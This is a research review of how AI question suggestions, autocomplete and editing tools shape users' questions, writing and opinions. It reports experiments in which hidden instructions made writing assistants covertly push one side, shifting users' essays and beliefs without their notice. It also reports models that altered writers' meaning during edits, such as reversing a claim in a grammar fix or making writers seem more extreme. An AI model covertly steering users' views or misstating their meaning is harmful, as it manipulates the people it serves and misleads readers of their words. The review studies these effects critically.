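The argument for suggested questions is that an empty text box favours people who already know what to ask. A resident may never have heard that someone has to seal a gas well after the gas runs out, but if a suggestion mentions it, she can ask about it. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) makes a similar argument for workplace software, where new users struggle to ask effective questions about an unfamiliar system.

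Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, compared suggested options with an open-ended chat box at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They gave 28 people a repetitive feed of posts. Half got an assistant that described the feed and offered clickable ways to change it, and half got a chat box that asked "How can I help you?" People with the options viewed an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1 for people with the chat box. Seven of the 14 people with the chat box didn't open it in the first five minutes, and four of those seven said they didn't know what to say.

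The options did not make people feel less in control. One participant said the options were "like a menu at a restaurant you've never been to". Of the nine people who came back for a third round, four switched to typing, which suggests that options can help people find their own words. The study is small, though, and choosing posts to look at is easier than forming a view on a drilling permit. The assistant with options also described people's habits to them, which may explain some of the results.

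Two other papers show how having to find the words can disadvantage users. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) finds that vaguely worded requests for advice received the least specific recommendations, even though the assistants were more likely to ask those users for clarification. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on finding live events. Menu users can narrow a large catalogue with a few clicks, but chat users have to describe what they want and wait. The paper argues that the resulting "prompting fatigue" particularly discourages exploration, although its data can't show whether exploring more would have led chat users to events they valued more.

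This evidence makes it likely that some people would ask fewer and worse questions without suggestions. It doesn't show that current suggestions are the right ones. When someone recognises an option as exactly what they wanted, it may have expressed a wish they already had or given them a new one.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows people as they explore an open-ended question of their own, showing suggested questions to some and none to others. The live tests at ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba compare one way of writing suggestions with another.

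In *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had 31 people answer questions about iPhones with the help of a chatbot. One version of the chatbot suggested messages people could send it. The suggestions led to more successful replies, but the quality of people's final answers did not differ significantly overall. Because the researchers supplied the questions, the experiment could not show whether suggestions change what people set out to learn.

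*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* tested a chatbot that ended its answers by hinting at what a supporter and an opponent might think. Its users tended to ask more questions and consider more perspectives when forming their opinions. They had to write those questions themselves, and clicking a ready-made question may not have the same effect.

In a direct test, researchers would recruit people who have a real decision to make, record what they want to know, and then randomly assign them to an assistant with or without suggested questions. The researchers could count how many of the original questions people pursued and how many new subjects they asked about, then ask participants a few weeks later which questions had been worth the time.

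## Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant can change what the resident tells other people when she writes her letter to the council, and perhaps what she believes. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people an assistant with a hidden slant. Their experiments provide good evidence that such a tool changes what people write, and reasonable evidence that it shifts their opinions a little for at least a few minutes. There is much less evidence on assistants that nobody has set to argue a side.

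### Restaurant reviews on a slanted keyboard

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, studied phone keyboards that suggest phrases for restaurant reviews. They first tested whether suggestions could be biased without anyone intending it. Online reviews are mostly positive, so they trained their system on equal numbers of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-star reviews, but its suggestions were still biased towards the positive. Raters found phrases suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias.

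The researchers then had 38 people write four reviews each, on their own phones, of restaurants they knew. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and more negative ones for the other two. In the instructions, the researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time and not as a hint about what to write. Other people later rated each sentence's positive and negative content on scales from 0 to 2.

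Positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is about three-quarters of the difference associated with rating a restaurant one star higher. Negative content did not differ significantly between the two, perhaps because even the negative keyboard offered more positive phrases than negative ones.

Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.1 with the negative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the keyboards changed what participants wrote but did not clearly change their opinions, although 38 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants made more favourable comments about the positive keyboard, so a company relying on user feedback might have kept the slant.

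### Separate effects on writing and belief

Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 participants, enough to detect a small change in opinion. About a third wrote about social media without help. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, that suggested text arguing either for or against social media. Whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant began generating a continuation, which the participant could accept word by word.

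The researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text to make the assistant favour one side, but when participants argued strongly for the opposite view, the model continued their argument. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 per cent when it finished a sentence the participant had started.

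People writing without help argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and that it is bad in 38 per cent. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds of arguing its side. The average opinion in a post moved about half a standard deviation towards the assistant's. Cornell University's summary by Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes people as twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, but the judges labelled individual sentences.

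The effect on beliefs was smaller. In the survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. On average, the positive assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both close to the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

People's writing therefore shifted more than twice as much as their stated beliefs. The two were measured differently, the first by averaging several sentences and the second by a single question. Still, readers of the posts would probably have overestimated how much the writers had changed their minds.

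Haste explains some of the slant in the writing. The task paid $1.50, and posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds showed the largest shift. But posts by people who spent four to six minutes also shifted, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, and mixed their own words with its suggestions in the rest.

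Few participants noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed. This breakdown is less certain because the researchers asked participants about their earlier views only at the end, to avoid committing them to an answer before they wrote, and using the assistant had slightly changed how they remembered those views. This does not affect the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

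### From social media to the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) tested the effect on more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested passages of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose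 of the study.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, which is about an eighth of the distance from a firm no to a firm yes. This difference can't be compared directly with the earlier study's figures, which are in standard deviations. Reading the list had a weaker effect. An earlier preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the essays also moved towards the AI's position.

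About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* both report that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci was more cautious, telling Dolan that mere exposure "may be enough". The caution is sensible, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to reject every suggestion. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less from it. People who rejected everything would therefore probably start further from the assistant's position, which would make a shift towards it harder to detect.

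In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could measure how far each person's views shifted. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with an assistant that used the newer GPT-4. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which reproduces Cornell's press release, says the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on voting rights and fracking. For example, if someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant might continue with an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

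Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and those without it did not. The slant was liberal on two topics and conservative on the other two, so a general drift of opinion in one political direction can't explain the result. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says the effect also appeared among people of different political leanings.

Most participants did not recognise the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

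The second study is a stronger test than the first because it covers more topics, uses newer models and, in one experiment, measures opinions beforehand. But it is not an independent replication, because four of its six authors also worked on the 2023 study.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

Survey results show that people's opinions changed, but not what happened while they were writing. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then showed each person a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking at particular moments.

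Participants typically started from their own experience, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When they paused to plan a sentence, the assistant offered one within a second or two. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People began to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion, which they found easier than working out what they thought.

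Participants often had a low standard for agreeing with a suggestion. Some accepted a sentence because it did not contradict anything they had planned to say, and some took its polished style as a sign of expertise. They then personalised it by shortening it or adding an example from their lives, but usually kept the underlying idea. Two participants eventually began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

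One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A series of true statements about harms can still produce a one-sided essay. Another participant disliked the assistant's positive suggestions and argued against them, keeping their own opinion but writing about topics the assistant had supplied.

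Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered. A minority found the suggestions a constant intrusion, and one, a trained writer, typed quickly to keep them from appearing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a session lasting roughly 250. The researchers estimated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds if nobody had stopped to consider them, based on the pauses of people writing without an assistant.

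The researchers then sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections, and checked whether people wrote about the topics the assistant had suggested.

| | Whole essay | Only the words people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of covering a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |

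The right-hand column shows that the link between suggestions and topics isn't limited to text people accepted from the assistant. This doesn't prove that the suggestions caused people to choose those topics, because the assistant continues whatever a person has written, so someone who has already started a sentence about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. The paper describes its work as "not strictly causal".

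Comparing the groups gives firmer evidence, because the original experiment assigned people to them at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. So the assistants changed what people wrote about. But the analysis did not link those topics to the survey answers, so it can't show that taking up a suggested topic is what changed people's minds.

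### Why opinions might change

The simplest explanation, that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't thought of, is probably incomplete, because reading the arguments in a list had less effect than using the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues add that their participants' writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas they would expect people persuaded by arguments to change gradually. This is weaker evidence, because a single suggestion can contain an argument.

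People saw the list once, before writing, and could skim it. The assistant's suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and fitted the sentence in progress, and they could insert them directly into the essay. Because the list and the assistant differed in all these ways at once, the comparison shows that the manner of delivery matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues appear to have narrowed their conclusion on this point, and the evidence supports the narrower version. In the preprint's abstract, they say the comparison shows that the influence comes partly from people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, they say only that making the biased information more accessible does not fully explain the effect.

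People may also infer their opinions from what they have written. In what psychologists call self-perception, somebody without a firm view reads their own essay and concludes that they must believe it. Cognitive dissonance is a related account, in which people dislike the mismatch between their essay and their opinion and adjust the opinion. In support, Jakesch and colleagues note that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so agreement may have caused the acceptance. Self-perception could apply even to people who accepted nothing, if the suggestions had slanted the sentences they typed themselves.

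Research on writing without AI gives this idea mixed support. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), writing from the opposing political perspective changed people's stated positions more than writing from their own. About four weeks later, the change was smaller but had not disappeared. The quality of the arguments did not predict who changed their position. In *Good reasons for bad behavior*, however, writing a story about a pregnant woman improved attitudes towards her no more than reading one did.

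Anchoring might also play a part. People's judgments often stay too close to the first value they see, even an arbitrary one. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. Estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, though the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. An assistant's first suggestion could have a similar effect, which would fit both the lack of awareness and the reported shift among people who rejected every suggestion. None of the co-writing experiments tested this. A test could vary how extreme the first suggestion was and see whether opinions followed.

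The remaining explanation is attention. A writer who spends several minutes considering one side's points will recall them more easily when answering an opinion survey, an effect that Williams-Ceci calls biased scanning. This fits the interviews in *Reactive Writers* well, and it can happen even if the writer accepts none of the suggested words. A list of arguments also directs attention to one side, so attention can explain the assistant's stronger effect only if suggestions that appear mid-sentence hold attention better than a list does. The time people spent looking at the suggestions makes this plausible.

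Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. Attention and self-perception seem the most likely candidates. Researchers could separate them by having some people watch a recording of another person's writing session, so that they see the same suggestions at the same moments but write nothing. If the viewers' opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, the act of writing would matter little.

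### Why warnings didn't help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told participants that the assistant was biased, some before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

Warnings have also reduced AI's influence on people in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that its training data favoured sources on the opposite side of politics from their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people were less likely to pick up an AI's bias while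 it helped them with a task if they had been warned that it could make mistakes.

These warnings may have succeeded because people knew what to discount. In a conversation, ChatGPT's argument stays visibly separate from the user's own. In co-writing, people make the suggestion part of their own sentence and add their own example, so a warning doesn't help them identify which of their thoughts to distrust. People who saw the political warning also had a reason to be suspicious, because they had been told the AI leaned towards their opponents. A general notice of bias doesn't necessarily give them one. Both explanations are after the fact, since no experiment has compared the same warning in a conversation and in co-writing.

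Describing an assistant's values may do more than calling it biased. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), 149 people from India and the United States wrote with an AI, and those who saw an overview of its supposed values relied on it less. But the study measured reliance on the AI, and accepting fewer suggestions may not protect people if opinions shift even among those who accept none.

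### Paid writers and short follow-ups

In all these experiments, volunteers wrote on a topic or type of text that the researchers had chosen, and most of the experiments paid them. They might have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find and gone along with it. Jakesch and colleagues reply that slow writers shifted too, and that only about 14 per cent of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about. Those are fair answers, but they don't show how people with a real stake in the topic would respond. For example, a resident worried about her water may read suggestions more critically than a participant earning $1.50.

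Participants answered the surveys soon after writing. Jakesch and colleagues describe the harm to their participants as minimal and the change in opinion as probably temporary. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not measure whether the change in their own participants' opinions lasted.

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots give a rough idea of how long a writing assistant's influence might last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites one in which five-minute chats designed to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. Most of the effect seems to disappear over longer periods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation with a persuader, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. These conversations were meant to persuade, so the figures may not apply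 to co-writing. If they did, a typical effect of a single session would be close to zero within a year.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that a single session could understate the influence of a tool that people use every day. They may be right, because frequent use could renew the effect before it fades, but people could also get used to the assistant and ignore it. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* include examples of both growing trust and growing irritation within one short task.

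### Assistants without a deliberate slant

The main limit is that the researchers set the assistants to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to find out what a language model could do, and they accept that most commercial tools will have less definite opinions. Naaman adds that when the 2023 paper came out, people asked why anyone would build a biased AI on purpose, and that deliberate bias has since become "a very plausible scenario". That is a reason to study slanted assistants, but it isn't evidence of how much ordinary ones change people's minds.

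*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people far more in conversation when researchers told them to argue for a side than when they discussed a topic naturally. If the same is true of co-writing, the shift of nearly half a point that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found is a poor estimate of an unmodified assistant's effect.

Ordinary tools can still slant a text. Arnold and colleagues balanced their keyboard's training data, but the keyboard still leaned positive. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers judged people who had written with AI to be more opinionated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models change a text's language and meaning when asked to edit it. These findings do not establish that the writers' own opinions changed. *Reactive Writers* suggests that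 even a fairly neutral tool may interrupt people's thinking, but says its implications are strongest for assistants that make opinionated suggestions.

An ordinary assistant probably has the most influence before the writer has taken a position. Jakesch and colleagues' model, without the second hidden instruction, tended to follow participants who argued firmly, and Arnold and colleagues found that their keyboard's lean was strongest at the start of a sentence and weaker in the middle. When the resident has typed only "I am writing to", her letter doesn't yet show whether she supports the permit, so the completion "express my concern about" reflects the model's tendencies more than her opinion. If she had first written that the royalties would pay for a new school roof, the same tool would probably have helped her argue for drilling.

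## When editing changes what a writer meant

When the resident asks the tool to tidy her finished letter, it changes "I'm not sure the benefits are worth it" to "The benefits do not justify the risks." She had already written down her position, so anyone can compare the two versions, but nobody can know what she would have written without the earlier suggestion, "express my concern about".

The original draft is an imperfect standard for what a writer meant, because people also change their position when they revise without help. So researchers have compared an AI's revision with the writer's own, or asked readers how they interpret each version.

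### Essays written before ChatGPT

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues, compares AI revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert, and revised their essays without AI. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the feedback.

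The models replaced far more of the wording than the students did. On a measure of how much the mix of words changed, where 0 means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, which made the essays less personal.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to revise the grammar, it reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though that no longer followed.

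Another essay opened with a car crash that injured friends of the student's roommate. The student mentioned a slippery road, then said that tiredness, distraction and alcohol affect drivers in general. GPT-5 mini's general revision listed impaired judgment and a lapse of attention among the causes of this crash. The student's draft ended warily, and both revisions made the position clearer. The student's own revision opposed popularising self-driving cars, while GPT-5 mini's supported their "continued development and careful integration", though its narrator still wouldn't buy one.

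When asked only to fix the grammar, GPT-5 mini kept this student's wariness, but it added a closing sentence about risks and uncertainties and changed a claim that the cars would be electric to "if self-driving cars are electric".

These examples show that a grammar request can change an essay's meaning, but the researchers did not count how often one changed its conclusion. The prompt for "minimal" edits told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so it is weaker evidence about small edits than its name implies. The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, but in some tests the models also received the expert's advice, which covered claims and evidence. Without that advice, the average shift in meaning was 0.010 to 0.013, depending on the model. With it, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of the unwanted changes may therefore have come from models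 following the expert's advice instead of the narrower instruction.

### What embedding distance can miss

Those shifts are distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder produces from a text, and encoders built for this purpose learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers often compare two embeddings, *x* and *y*, by their cosine similarity:

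$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more they differ. Abdulhai and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, plotted each essay as a point, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. For general revisions, the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards an area that contained none of the students' essays.

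The main weakness of this method is that two texts can be close together on the map and still disagree. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reports that encoders of this kind group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. In an example about grant funding from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. This measure might therefore barely detect Claude Haiku's reversal of the perks and the drawbacks.

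Embeddings can also exaggerate a change in meaning. A model that turns first-person anecdotes into formal prose may greatly change an essay's embedding without changing its opinion, so if the embeddings of many edited essays shift in the same direction, that could partly reflect a shared style.

Length can have a similar effect. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 for their first ten words to 0.968 for their first 150. With a second it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third it barely changed. Liu had earlier reported that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same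 length, 81 per cent of that difference remained. Length is therefore a concern when Abdulhai and colleagues ask models to expand or complete an essay, but less so when they ask for a similar word count.

By default, one of the encoders in the essay study ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That would cut off the conclusion of many essays. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern with a Google encoder, so a cut-off probably doesn't explain their result. But someone still has to read the texts to find out whether an edit changed the writer's position, because reversing a conclusion can cause only a small shift, while a large shift can be mostly style.

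### Essays that stayed neutral

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the chatbot write any of it. The other 27 relied heavily on the chatbot. The researchers then had GPT-4o read the essays and label the position each one took.

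The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy chatbot users than among people who wrote without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided.

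The experiment can't show that the AI-written essays fail to convey what the users really thought, as the researchers conclude, though that may be true. Participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The questionnaire before the task covered participants' attitudes to AI and writing, not their views on money. Many participants also had no earlier position for the chatbot to change. One told it, "Now reach a conclusion", and it answered that money plays a crucial role but is not the only thing that matters.

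The researchers also studied professional writing, using peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI, according to detection software. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10 and the human reviews 4.13, though the study's abstract describes this gap as a full point. AI reviews were 32 per cent less likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58 per cent less likely to criticise it, but more than twice as likely to praise the paper's reproducibility.

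Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these gaps. The reviewers could still have differed in how carefully they read, since someone who breaks the conference's rules by having AI write a review may also have spent less time on the paper. Nobody knows what those reviewers would have written without AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence of changed meaning than the student essays.

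### How readers judged edited paragraphs

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* avoids several of these problems by having each writer produce both versions and asking people to judge them. In the main study, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 1,501 British adults three political proposals each. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. Unlike the assistants in the co-writing experiments, none of the models was told to favour a side.

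The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. The writers changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and when they did, the changes were usually very small. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases and their own in about 16 per cent.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out cases in which writers preferred their own version, so it covers text people might plausibly have sent. The AI versions changed readers' impressions on all 29 dimensions. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed less angry and more optimistic, and the odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high.

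Writing a paragraph before using the AI reduced the distortion but did not prevent it. Across the 20 dimensions rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. The average fell to 6.0 when the researchers told the AI to "improve" the writer's finished paragraph and to 4.8 when they told it to "rewrite" it.

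People whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with only 2.6 points for those near the top. If the same applies to letters, writing like the resident's "I'm not sure" is the most likely to end up sounding certain.

This seems to conflict with the neutral essays about money, possibly because Röttger and colleagues' models were always given the writer's position, while many of the people writing about money asked the chatbot an open question. A model might strengthen a position it is given but produce a balanced one otherwise. No experiment has tested this, and the two studies also measured opinions differently.

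The distortion may also affect readers' behavior and opinions. In a follow-up with 802 people, readers could entrust up to 20p to a paragraph's writer, and they gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger when readers in the main study had judged the original and AI-assisted versions very differently, and the AI-assisted versions were no more persuasive when the two had been judged similarly. But the AI changed weak paragraphs the most, so the larger effects may partly reflect how poor the originals were.

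The study covers only British political writing, in an experiment where the writers had little at stake. The models in the main study date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Warnings, instructions and selection

Writers welcomed some of these changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average tolerance was 80.8 for AI making their writing clearer but only 35.0 for AI making their politics seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore tested whether a warning would make writers more careful. They showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up about these tendencies before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

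The researchers next tried to reduce the distortion in the models themselves, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be due to chance. (The increase was larger than in the main study because the AI worked only from lists of reasons.)

Choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers used readers' ratings from the main study to train one model to predict how extreme a draft would seem, and another to predict the same for the writer's own paragraph. The system then chose the draft that best matched the writer's paragraph, with an extra penalty for seeming more extreme. This reduced the increase in extremity by about 55 per cent, to 3.4 points.

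With the selection step, writers preferred the AI's paragraph 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent without it. The selected drafts also did less to make writers seem clear, confident and knowledgeable, probably because readers tend to associate those qualities with strong opinions. A company that judged the selection step by user preference would have a reason to switch it off.

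### Whether approval settles the matter

One objection is that a change in meaning doesn't matter if the writer approves the edit. People have long used editors and speechwriters, and a politician who reads a speech before giving it is responsible for what it says. A first draft may also express the writer's opinion badly. When writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI's paragraph, they said in 52 per cent of cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

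The objection is stronger for revision than for completion. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI tool for people offering mental health support online. Participants who wrote first and then revised with the AI described working together with it, while several who edited text the AI supplied felt more like proofreaders than authors.

But people can feel that a text is theirs without having checked its meaning. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that people accepted more suggestions, and felt more ownership of the text, when the AI matched their style. They also revised less with AI than without it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones, mainly because of qualities such as readability. Readable text may need fewer corrections, but it can still misstate what the author thinks. People can also approve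 changes with very little attention, since most commercial writing tools let them accept all the changes at once, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) points out.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with how the writers described themselves. Overall, the AI's paragraphs gave readers a less accurate picture than the writers' own paragraphs did. This is the study's most direct evidence against the objection that the AI expressed people's opinions better than they could.

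Writers may miss this shift because they already know what they think and may read the text with that in mind. They also can't tell what a stranger would infer from it. A shift of four or five points is small enough that a writer may reasonably approve any one paragraph, even if the shifts add up across many writers.

Röttger and colleagues doubt that people accept the distortion out of ignorance, because the warnings made no difference. Writers may knowingly accept seeming a little more extreme in exchange for clearer prose, in which case their approval is a real choice. But the warnings described only what AI tends to do, so a writer could believe them and still think their own paragraph was fine. A better test would show writers how readers judged both of their paragraphs before the writers chose between them.

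The resident is responsible for the letter she approved, and the council can fairly hold her to it, but her approval is much weaker evidence of what she thinks. A council that counts letters for and against the permit may also want to know how many writers were unsure, and it can't learn that from letters where the tool has replaced "I'm not sure".

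## Effects across many users

If the council receives a thousand letters, the direction of an editing tool's changes can matter more than their size. Suppose one tool shifts each letter's position on drilling in a random direction, typically by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts mostly cancel out, and the average position moves by only about 0.3 points (10 divided by the square root of 1,000). If another tool shifts every letter 2 points against drilling, the average also moves 2 points, about six times as far, although each writer sees a much smaller change.

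Random errors cancel out only if they are independent. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same model and so make correlated errors and decisions. If a model misreads a common phrase, it may do so for everyone who uses it. Switching to another company's model helps only if that model tends to make different errors.

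### Nine models and their shared tilt

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lean the same way. They gave nine language models from five families human-written tweets and single-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve the tweets and turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. LinkedIn used to offer a similar feature but has replaced it with a proofreader.

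The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embeddings with those of texts already labelled for or against. This method classified 87 per cent of the tweets and 90 per cent of the arguments correctly. To measure the effect of editing, they subtracted the original text's score from the edited version's. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the average score towards support on five of the six tweet topics, including feminism and abortion, and away from it on atheism. If the model had only made everyone sound more certain, supporters and opponents would have moved apart and the average would have stayed about the same.

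In their own summary of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that several models favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was an exception, showing little bias on most topics. A model's stated opinion did not reliably predict its edits, since models whose stated opinion of atheism was favourable tended to edit posts against it.

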